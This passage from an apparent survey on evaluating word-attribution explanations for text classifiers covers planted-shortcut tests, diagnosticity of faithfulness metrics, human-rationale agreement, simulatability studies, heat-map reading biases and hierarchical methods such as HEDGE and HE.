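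If researchers stamp a watermark only on positive images, a model may classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing. The correct explanation then highlights the empty corner where the watermark would have been. For Zhou and colleagues, the correct region therefore includes every place where a clue for any class could appear. They tested five attribution methods on bird photographs altered in various ways, using classifiers with over 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, but when the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP assigned that area only 69% of the attribution on average, when nearly 100% would have been correct.

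For text, they labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer learned to classify over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 10.3% of the attention, averaged over eleven training runs. A plausible reason is that the network computes attention over vectors that already combine each word with its neighbours, so it can get information about an article from the next word's vector.

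In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were also all "the" or all "a", but the choice was random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention, and the random ones received about 12.6%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select words from a review and classify it using only those words, as some models in ERASER do. These models selected almost only articles, but in the harder version they often included useless ones. Because the classifier sees only the selected words, it can't have used any others, but it may not have used all the selected ones. Training such models normally includes a penalty for selecting scattered words, which Zhou and colleagues removed because the correct words in this experiment are scattered.

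### Testing the tests

Researchers can also use known answers to evaluate the metrics themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four explanations of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked worst on sufficiency but best on the share of words one has to erase before the classifier changes its decision.

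To find out which metrics to trust, they introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used to evaluate soft erasure. For a metric $F$, it is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ gives explanation $u$ a better score than $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. With no explanations of known faithfulness, they used an attribution method's scores as $u$ and random ones as $v$. With BERT, average diagnosticity was 76.7% for comprehensiveness and 73.6% for sufficiency, compared with 67.6% for the share of words erased. A metric that records only whether erasing the top word changes the decision reached 8.1%, mainly because it usually gives both explanations the same score.

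This is weaker support for erasure scores than it appears. It assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than random scores, which is plausible for most texts, but a metric could pass by ranking them above random scores and still fail to rank a good method above a mediocre one. Two of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations, LIME and leave-one-out, also erase words, as the metrics do, which may have raised the figures. With different datasets and methods, Zhao and Aletras found that normalised comprehensiveness did worse than chance.

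Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations with better-founded labels. They tested metrics for explanations that language models write in words, but the same idea could apply to word attributions. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer, then ask both whether she is a singer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. In the main experiments, they made the edits by adding false facts to the prompt.

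They compared seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of the metrics damage the model's written reasoning, which counts as faithful if the answer then changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, the filler-tokens metric replaces it with dots, and the adding-mistakes metric inserts errors. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which counts as faithful if the answer stays the same. CC-SHAP computes SHAP scores for the input words, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how well the two sets agree. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. The counterfactual-edits metric inserts a word into the input, and the explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word.

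The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works for both reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
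| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, before | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, after | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
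| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

No metric consistently beat 0.5, the score expected from choosing at random. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above chance in five of eight cases, but even its best score was 0.609. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. The filler tokens metric scored 0.824 on fact checking with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so a metric that works on one language model may do worse than chance on another.

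The scores near zero are less alarming than they look because simulatability and counterfactual edits give yes-or-no results. Most pairs therefore end in a tie, which the formula counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of filler tokens, its score on fact checking with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

The known answers also contain errors. If an edit worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for fact checking but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the false facts contradicted well-known ones. CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on analogies is therefore hard to interpret. Four of the metrics were also tested on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters and did not consistently improve.

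*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows why the direction of a difference needs checking too. It tested several metrics for written reasoning on two models whose ranking was already known from a separate criterion. Every metric gave them significantly different scores, but one of the metrics based on masking the model's attention ranked them in the wrong order.

### Changing the text or the model

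Consistency tests don't require an answer key. They rest on Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption and check whether two nearly identical texts that get the same answer from the model also receive similar scores. Ju and colleagues describe an attack by Sinha and colleagues on LIME and integrated gradients. The attack replaced fewer than 10% of the words on average but lowered the rank correlation between the old and new scores by more than 20%. Sinha and colleagues concluded that both methods are fragile.

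Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed, in which case a faithful attribution should change too. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because in a two-class task even a model that reasons at random gives the same answer half the time.

To show this without relying on attribution methods, whose reliability was in dispute, they trained a model that selects 20% of the words in a film review sentence and bases its answer only on those. If the selected words change, the information behind the answer has changed. They then searched for near-synonyms that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the answer. With 10% of the words replaced, they found versions of 31.8% of the sentences whose selected words didn't overlap with the original selection at all, even counting synonyms as identical. With 20% replaced,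 the figure was 50.5%.

Ju and colleagues searched for the worst cases, so their experiment shows that a model's reasoning can change while its answer stays the same, but not how often ordinary rewording causes this. The result still undermines the conclusion that unstable scores must come from a bad method. They recommend running consistency tests on models trained to resist such attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions. A planted shortcut might be a better safeguard. If one known token determines the label, rewording the rest of the sentence shouldn't affect the reasoning much, and an attribution that shifts away from that token is probably wrong. Running LIME twice on the same sentence is also a useful control, because any difference must come from its random sampling.

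A weight-randomisation check keeps the text the same and randomises the model's trained weights. An attribution method fails if its scores hardly change. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers. In a related check, the researcher trains a second model on randomly shuffled labels and compares the attributions for the two models.

These checks avoid Ju and colleagues' objection because the researcher knows that the model has changed. But they can only detect methods whose scores don't depend on the model. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did, but those scores would be meaningless. It is also hard to decide how much the scores should change. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies each gradient by the word's embedding, so if the researcher randomises everything except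 the embeddings, the scores before and after may look similar just because they share those embeddings.

### From planted clues to natural evidence

A method that finds one planted shortcut can miss much of another. With the LSTM on IMDb reviews, gradient times input found every planted token for the single-token shortcut but only 35% for the token-in-context shortcut. Natural evidence differs from these shortcuts much more than they differ from each other. A film review may express its verdict in ten places and contradict it in two, whereas a planted shortcut determines the label by itself and has no counter-examples. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that other shortcuts and models might give different results.

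The known answer also becomes less exact as the task becomes more natural. Zhou and colleagues showed this by raising $r$, so that the original image again helped to predict the label. Suppose a classifier is always right. At $r = 0.5$, the added clue should get all the credit for its accuracy. At $r = 0.8$, the clue alone gives an accuracy of 1, the original image alone gives at most 0.8, and guessing gives 0.5. Under the Shapley formula, the clue should then get at least 0.7 of the credit, though other definitions of credit would allow other shares. With fully natural text, researchers don't know these accuracies, so they can't calculate even a range.

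A method's failure to find a planted shortcut is therefore more informative than its success. If it can't find one invented token that determines the label, we have little reason to trust it with subtler evidence in the same model. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before any real use by training a similar model that has to rely on a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. This seems sensible because the results in Bastings and colleagues' benchmark depend so much on the model and the details of the method.

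Neither benchmark includes a large language model. Walker and Ewetz's coverage test for CAGE did use such models, but its answer key lists sentences relevant to the question, and the model may not have used them. Work on this has begun; Sun's thesis, for example, includes a framework for evaluating highlights that explain how language models use their context.

Researchers could also plant evidence in the prompt instead of the training data, such as a sentence giving the founding year of an invented company. If a model gives the correct year with that sentence and can't without it, it must have used the sentence, and a faithful attribution should rank the year near the top. Removing the sentence to confirm this is itself an erasure, but the researchers choose what to remove before they run any attribution method.

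## How are readability and plausibility measured?

Tests with planted clues and erasure scores compare an attribution with the model, so they don't need human readers. Plausibility and readability depend on people, and researchers measure them in four ways. To measure plausibility, they compare the highlighted words with words that annotators marked. They also ask readers for ratings, which measure whatever quality the readers are asked to rate. To measure how useful an explanation is, they test whether readers can predict the model's output using it. Finally, they calculate a score that estimates how readable people would find an explanation, which is cheaper than asking them.

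### Agreement with marked words

ERASER's datasets contain rationales that people marked, and DeYoung and colleagues compare attributions with them using three measures. The simplest, token F1, counts words. Precision $P$ is the share of the selected words that the annotators also marked, recall $R$ is the share of the marked words that the attribution selected, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Intersection over union (IOU) compares two unbroken stretches of text by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number that at least one of them covers. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matches too strict, because an extra token rarely changes the meaning. They count a stretch as a match if its IOU with a marked stretch exceeds 0.5, and calculate F1 from whole stretches instead of words.

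Suppose an annotator marks "a waste of time" in "The film is a waste of time", and an attribution ranks the words in the order "waste", "film", "time", "of", "a", "is", "the".

| Words selected | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IOU of the best stretch | F1 over stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste, film, time | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |
| waste, film, time, of | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

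Adding "of" to the highlight joins "waste" and "time" into one stretch and raises both F1 scores, whether or not that word affected the model. The score over stretches rises much more, so it favours continuous highlights.

The two scores can also rank models differently. For Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues trained a model that selects words and classifies the review from those words alone. When they used human rationales in training, the model had a token F1 of 0.285 and an IOU-based F1 of 0.124. Without them, the token F1 rose to 0.322 and the IOU-based F1 fell to 0.012.

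Both scores require choosing a cut-off, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve uses every possible cut-off in the ranking. In the example, the marked words have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, and precision at those ranks is 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. The mean of these precisions, 0.80, approximates the area. In a long text, a random ranking scores about as much as the share of words that annotators marked, so a high score may be weak evidence of a good ranking. On the common-sense questions in CoS-E, random rankings scored 0.594, higher than gradients (0.585) or LIME (0.544).

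On Movie Reviews, the methods' ranking by agreement with people was the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness. Attention agreed most with people (area 0.417) and had the lowest comprehensiveness, LIME agreed least (area 0.280) and had the highest comprehensiveness, and gradients came between them on both measures.

Annotators disagree, so a method that imitated one of them perfectly would not score 1 against another. When DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with each other or with the majority, the average F1 ranged from 0.617 on BoolQ to 0.871 on FEVER. Agreement can also come from superficial features of the text. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) reports that controlling for position and length can substantially change how well a model seems to match readers' highlights. A word-frequency rule that predates language models captured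 half as much of the readers' behaviour as a model did.

Comparisons are even harder for models that generate text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution score is meaningless unless we know which question it is meant to answer. If we ask why the model produced a particular next token, the tokens it has just written are real inputs and may deserve high scores. But if we ask which part of the prompt led to the output, the credit has to go to the prompt, as when "black" in a prompt accounts for "noir" in the output. The same method therefore produces a different attribution map for each question. Annotators usually mark evidence in the source text, so comparing a map with their marks would penalise a correct answer to the next-token question.

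### Why agreement cannot certify faithfulness

Researchers have often treated agreement with people as evidence of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues cite the example of Murdoch and colleagues, who compared explanations of the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a restaurant review. Murdoch and colleagues preferred their own method because it was the only one that scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person understands the phrase that way, but the classifier might have processed it differently.

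To show how far a model can depart from human reasoning, Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about documents. The model chose the right option 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. It kept 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

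People would expect the model's answer to depend heavily on the question, and annotators would probably mark the words in the document that answer it. If the model chose many answers without using the question, a faithful explanation of those answers would look wrong to them. An explanation that highlighted the question would match their expectations better but be less faithful.

The experiment does not quite prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them. The options and the document may point to the same answer as the question, just as either "great" was enough for the toy classifier. Shapley values might then still give the question some credit. An empty question is also an unfamiliar input. But the argument against human marks requires only that the model's evidence differ from a person's for some predictions, and the shortcuts that other researchers have found in film reviews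 provide more examples.

Ju and colleagues still give some weight to agreement between attributions and human rationales. Most attribution methods have no access to human rationales, so if a method reproduces them, the information may well have come from the model. Disagreement is much less informative, since the method could be inaccurate or the model could reason strangely. Agreement is also weaker evidence if a simple rule about word frequency can produce some of it.

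#### Human rationales in an erasure test

Carton and colleagues scored human rationales with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures that researchers normally apply to attributions. They used six datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa. They subtracted the usual sufficiency score from 1 so that a higher score is better for both measures.

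Human rationales did not reliably score well on erasure tests. Their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 with RoBERTa, the most accurate model. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests. A method that reproduced these rationales exactly would therefore get mediocre scores.

Some of the low scores arise because annotators left out relevant text. In one FEVER example, the claim concerns the release year of the album *No Way Out*, but the human rationale omits the album's title and has a sufficiency of 0.005. In another example, annotators marked only the first of two personal attacks in a comment. Removing it left the second in place and hardly changed the prediction, so comprehensiveness was 0.001.

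In other cases, a reasonable rationale gets a low score because the model is flawed. An e-SNLI item says that a man "sits" on a couch and then that he is "laying" on it. The annotators marked those two verbs as the contradiction. Removing them changed the model's output almost completely (a comprehensiveness of 0.999), but the verbs alone did not preserve it (a sufficiency of 0.002). Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the model's failure to learn the rule a person would apply.

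They also removed random words from the human rationales, a few at a time, and tracked both scores. For film reviews and personal attacks, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast. This means the rationales contain redundant evidence, because the remaining words are still enough for the prediction and so are the words returned to the rest of the text. The pattern was mostly reversed for e-SNLI and MultiRC, where the words in a rationale depend on one another. An attribution that picks out just enough words for the model can therefore have low recall on a film review only because the annotators marked the same verdict several times.

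Words with a low sufficiency score can still be useful. On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the rationales alone than from the full text. The rationales left out distracting text. The passages people mark can be good evidence for the right answer even if a particular model did not use them.

### Ratings and the rule against human judgement

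Researchers can ask readers to rate how convincing an explanation is, how easy it is to read, or how much it helped them. The same explanation can score high on one of these questions and low on another.

*CafGa* (2025) measured how helpful people find explanations. It introduced an interactive tool that lets people choose how finely to divide a language model's input before they see attribution scores. Ten participants used the tool to make explanations that helped them understand the model. In a second phase, participants rated the human-made explanations most helpful in 64% of comparisons. This suggests that people often prefer units that other people have chosen, but it does not show that those explanations were more faithful.

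Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of faithfulness tests, because people do not know how the model reasoned. They also reject human labels as a standard for faithfulness. An explanation should be as accurate for a wrong prediction as for a right one, but labels and marked evidence describe what the model should have done. They cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts put too much trust in explanations.

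Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to how well people perform with a system's help. They imagine a heat map that highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. This map would improve users' decisions without being faithful. The example is extreme, but they argue that the same thing will happen whenever explanations look even slightly more sensible for correct answers than for wrong ones.

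### Asking readers to predict the model

In a prediction test, readers predict what the model will output instead of giving their opinion of the explanation. This measures what researchers call simulatability. Readers may not know whether an explanation is accurate, but researchers can check their predictions against the model's actual outputs.

This makes such tests hard to exclude under Jacovi and Goldberg's own scheme. Under the model assumption, an explanation fails if it implies a different decision from the model's, but a heat map implies no decision by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg note that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to supply one by predicting the model's decision from the input and the explanation. Readers then make a prediction rather than judge the explanation's quality. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) accordingly describes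 simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, readers predict the model's output for a text. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text with its output and explanation, then predict what the model will do when someone changes the text.

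The punctuation trick defeats the forward version. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 80% of reviews correctly, and readers can easily tell the correct label. Without explanations, they can match the classifier 80% of the time by always predicting the correct label. With the imagined heat map, they can predict the correct label when content words are highlighted and the opposite label when punctuation is highlighted. They will then match the classifier every time without learning anything about how it works.

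A misleading explanation would be much less likely to pass a counterfactual test. Readers who believed that a comma had determined the label would predict that deleting it would change the output, and they would usually be wrong. Using this test seems a better response to Jacovi and Goldberg than excluding readers altogether. However, readers could also fail because they didn't understand an accurate explanation, so the test can't measure faithfulness separately from readability.

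Researchers can also prevent such leaks by withholding explanations during the test. *ConSim* (2025) evaluates explanations that are based on patterns inside a model. Participants first receive a description of the task, then study examples with the model's outputs and, in some conditions, explanations. Finally, they predict the model's outputs for new examples. Comparing participants who had explanations with those who didn't shows what the explanations contributed.

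#### What the tests found

Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output have had discouraging results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods with text and tabular data. Only LIME with tabular data and a prototype-based method in the counterfactual test clearly helped. LIME did well in many erasure tests on text, but it did not clearly help people predict a text classifier's output.

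Participants' ratings of explanation quality did not predict which explanations helped them. Researchers therefore can't tell whether explanations are useful just by asking people to rate their quality.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) points out that many earlier studies had also failed to show a clear benefit, and proposes letting participants edit a text and see how the prediction and explanation change. Participants must also edit texts to lower the model's confidence, which tests whether they know what affects it. Both changes bring the study closer to how a developer would examine a model, but participants can then learn about the model from its responses as well as from the explanations.

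#### Replacing the readers with a model

Human participants are expensive, so researchers increasingly use models in their place. Sun trains a second model, with the same architecture as the first, to predict the first model's outputs from text with the explanations added. Sun uses the gain in prediction accuracy to estimate how useful each type of explanation would be to people. This relies on earlier evidence that simulatability rises with people's assessments of usefulness, but that evidence is hard to reconcile with the ratings in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. The second model might also learn from patterns in the explanations that no person would notice.

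*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a large language model to predict how other language models would answer changed questions about a text. Among explanations that put attribution scores into words, those that named the most influential sentence helped most. Adding influential tokens to the sentence made the explanation less helpful. When a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose, the gains were very small.

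Fluent wording evidently does not make an explanation more informative. But a language model can read an awkward list as easily as a smooth paragraph, so this is only weak evidence about whether fluency would help a person.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can also succeed without using the explanation. A capable simulator asked how another model will answer a factual question can answer it and assume that the other model will do the same. Its accuracy will then be high regardless of the explanation. The paper cites Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations help more with tasks that require a skill than with tasks that require knowledge. Researchers can check whether such findings hold for people by giving people and language models the same test, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* does.

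### Automatic proxies for readability

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate readability without human readers. The explanations it evaluates describe patterns that a language model has learned, called concepts, instead of scoring the words of one text. A concept is a function that maps the model's internal values at a token to a number, called its activation. One can describe a concept by listing the tokens that activate it most.

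Li and colleagues assume that people find such a list readable when its tokens are similar in meaning. A list such as "north", "west", "east" and "South" is coherent, whereas "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician" is not. Their best measure takes the embeddings of two tokens, here $u$ and $v$, and calculates the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

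The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

To check the measure, Li and colleagues had three people rate concepts from 1 to 5. The Kendall correlation between pairs of raters was 0.74 to 0.81 for the lists of input tokens. The automatic measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.56. A more expensive method, in which GPT-4 summarises a concept and then predicts its activations, reached 0.54 but gave less consistent results when repeated. Li and colleagues recommend their measure for sorting large numbers of concepts and human raters for more careful work. That seems right, since the measure matches the raters' scores noticeably less well than the raters match each other.

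They also measured faithfulness by changing the model's internal values to strengthen or remove a concept and recording the effect on its output. The correlations between the readability and faithfulness measures ranged from 0.0 to 0.3, so the more readable concepts were not generally less faithful. This is mild evidence against a conflict between the two qualities. However, most results come from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a correlation across existing concepts does not show what would happen if researchers required every concept to be readable.

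The measure does not transfer directly to text attributions, because the words in a good highlight may have quite different meanings, like "not" and "bad". For highlights, length is a more natural proxy, and LIME already caps the number of words. But a short highlight may still be hard to understand, and even one that is easy to understand may give people the wrong idea.

### How readers misread heat maps

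A heat map can communicate a score only if people read the colour correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether they do. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short reviews with coloured words and rated how important one word in each had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so the length or meaning of a word would not have affected the 7,500 ratings if readers had taken in only the colour.

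Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. The same colour received lower ratings in longer sentences, and participants gave higher ratings as the study went on.

Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also received higher ratings, which suggests that readers mixed their own view of the review with what the heat map showed. One participant rated a full stop highlighted in red only 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. Such readers would underestimate explanations that reveal something strange about a model.

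Schuff and colleagues replicated the effects of word length and sentence length with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. A third study, with 60 participants and 9,000 ratings, used real integrated-gradients scores instead of random colours, and word length still affected the ratings.

That study also tried two remedies. A bar chart above the words, with equal space for each word, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted errors removed the upward drift over time, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other biases remained with either remedy. The bar chart is still useful because it made people's readings more accurate without changing the attribution scores.

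Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 crowdworkers sentences from Wikipedia, coloured using random scores for 64 workers and SHAP scores for the other 36. Word length again influenced the ratings. With random scores, a moderately coloured word in a phrase such as "New York" seemed more important if the word to its left had a stronger colour. If the two words did not belong to the same phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour made the word seem less important.

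With SHAP scores, neighbours in the same phrase also changed the ratings, but the effect came from the word on the right and could raise or lower them, so the details may depend on the scores used. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist and do not claim to predict them for every display or audience. But they question whether researchers should keep scoring single words, since readers combine some of them into phrases anyway.

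## How are words grouped, and what does requiring continuous phrases rule out?

Classifiers combine words, and a list of single-word scores cannot show how. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting", which a sentiment classifier labels negative. Erasing "interesting" makes the output less negative, so leave-one-out scores that word as evidence for the negative label. Shapley values divide the phrase's negative effect between its two words. Neither result shows that "interesting" is positive by itself and that "not" reverses it.

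Jin and colleagues measure what a combination adds by subtracting the scores of its parts from the score of the whole. Suppose scores run from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). If "interesting" scores 0.6, "not" scores −0.1 and "not interesting" scores −0.7, the parts add up to 0.5, so combining them changes the score by −1.2.

This subtraction works only if each part's score excludes the influence of the other. If a researcher scores "interesting" while "not" is next to it, the score already reflects the negation. Jin and colleagues therefore score a word across many contexts. For "very" in "The film is very interesting", they sample other words that could stand beside it, mask "very" in each version, and average the changes in the output.

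Even a short sentence has too many possible groups of words to score them all this way. Hierarchical attribution keeps the number small by merging words step by step into larger groups and scoring each one. A 20-word sentence takes 19 merges, which gives 39 groups including the single words.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced this approach in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* with a method called ACD. ACD starts with single words and extends a phrase by one neighbouring word at a time, ranking the possible extensions by how much they add to the phrase's score. In their toy example, "very" and "good" form a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes it negative.

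ACD also helped explain why a network had wrongly classified a film review as positive. The network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, but it scored the two together as positive, so the mistake lay in how it combined the phrases. Word scores would not have revealed this.

### Splitting a text at its weakest interaction

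HEDGE, one of the three methods in the earlier comparison of erasure rules, works from the top down (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*). It starts with the whole text and cuts it in two where the two sides interact least. It then compares all the possible cuts in both pieces, makes the one with the weakest interaction, and continues until only single words are left.

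To measure the interaction between two neighbouring pieces $a$ and $b$, they calculate

$$\gamma = f(S \cup \{a, b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S).$$

Here $f(S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when only the pieces in $S$ are present and padding tokens replace the rest. If $a$ and $b$ have independent effects, $\gamma$ is 0. HEDGE takes a Shapley-weighted average of $\gamma$ over different sets $S$. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of pieces, so HEDGE uses only pieces close to $a$ and $b$. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that words and phrases usually interact most strongly with their neighbours.

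For the negative review "a waste of good performance", LIME picks out "waste". HEDGE gives its highest score to "waste of good", which shows that the classifier did not treat "good" as praise here.

Chen and colleagues also tried merging from the bottom up, which worked less well. In the same review, "waste" and "good" joined the same group only at the last merge. The researchers argue that estimates of interaction are less accurate at the start because the text is in many small pieces, and that early errors then affect every later merge.

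HEDGE handles repeated evidence poorly because it cuts where $\gamma$ is lowest, even when that value is negative. In the toy classifier that needs only one "great", a text with two of them gives $\gamma = 0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$. HEDGE would therefore cut between the two "greats" first, as if they were unrelated, although the effect of erasing one depends entirely on whether the other is present.

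#### HEDGE's test with people

Chen and colleagues also tested whether HEDGE's explanations help people guess a model's prediction. They showed nine Amazon Mechanical Turk annotators 100 film reviews from IMDb, each with the top-scoring words or phrases from different methods. For each explanation, the annotators guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative", or answered "N/A" if they couldn't tell. HEDGE and ACD sometimes give their highest score to a very long phrase, so the researchers limited phrases to five words.

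Guesses based on HEDGE matched an LSTM's prediction 89% of the time, compared with 85% for LIME, 82% for leave-one-out and 68% for ACD. Four approximations of Shapley values ranged from 56% to 78%. HEDGE's lead over LIME is small for a study of 100 reviews.

HEDGE's figure also varied by model, falling to 84% for a convolutional network and 75% for BERT, although BERT was the most accurate of the three at 97%. Chen and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Annotators who ignored the explanation and judged every review correctly would have matched BERT 97% of the time. The actual annotators were therefore probably relying on the phrases, which often misled them or left them unable to guess.

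This is a forward-simulation test, so phrases can score well merely because they reveal the label. The annotators also saw only the top-scoring features, not the hierarchy. None of the methods forms groups of scattered words, so the study can't show whether people need groups to be continuous.

### Merging the groups that interact most

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, work from the bottom up and allow any two groups to merge, however far apart they are. Their method, HE, builds on an existing attribution method such as leave-one-out or LIME. The interaction between two groups is the change in one group's attribution when the other is removed, plus the same change in reverse:

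$$\phi_{ij} = \bigl|A(g_i) - A^{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr| + \bigl|A(g_j) - A^{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|.$$

Here $A(g_i)$ is the attribution score of group $g_i$, and $A^{-g_j}(g_i)$ is its score when group $g_j$ has been removed.

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether "At the hotel, a buffet is available every morning" entails "The hotel has a buffet". The sentences are modelled on an example from the paper, and the probabilities are invented. HE has merged "has" and "a" into one group and now measures how that group interacts with "available".

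| Words erased | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| "has a" | 0.60 |
| "available" | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.50 |

With leave-one-out, "has a" scores 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 in the full text but only 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 without "available", a shift of 0.30. Removing "has a" lowers the score of "available" from 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 to 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, also a shift of 0.30. The interaction score is the sum of the two shifts, 0.60.

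The two shifts are always equal with leave-one-out, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, an earlier version of the paper. Each shift is $0.95 - 0.60 - 0.55 + 0.50$, the same four-part difference that HEDGE uses, with all the other words left in place. With LIME, the two shifts can differ.

Unlike HEDGE, HE takes absolute values, so it also detects words that make each other redundant. In the toy classifier with two "greats", each scores 0 when the other is present and 0.8 when the other is removed. Their interaction score is 1.6, the highest in the sentence, so HE merges them first and gives the pair its own score of 0.8, which single-word attributions lack.

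#### The merging loop and its cost

HE starts with every word as its own group and calculates the interaction score of every pair. It merges the pair with the highest score, gives the new group an attribution score, and calculates its interaction score with each of the other groups. It repeats this until all the words are in one group. If "has a" and "available" have the highest interaction score at some step, HE merges them into a group that scores 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. This is less than the sum of their separate scores, 0.75, because erasing either part removes most of the evidence.

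A text of $n$ words has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to score at the start. The first merge creates $n-2$ new pairs, the next $n-3$, and so on down to 1, for a total of $(n-1)^2$ interaction scores. With leave-one-out, each score takes about three runs of the model. A 20-word sentence needs 361 scores and about 1,080 runs, and a 200-word text needs almost 120,000 runs. Ju and colleagues estimate that storing earlier outputs would halve the number of runs. *CafGa* notes that both HEDGE and HE struggle with long inputs, which is a serious limitation now that prompts to large language models can be thousands of words long.

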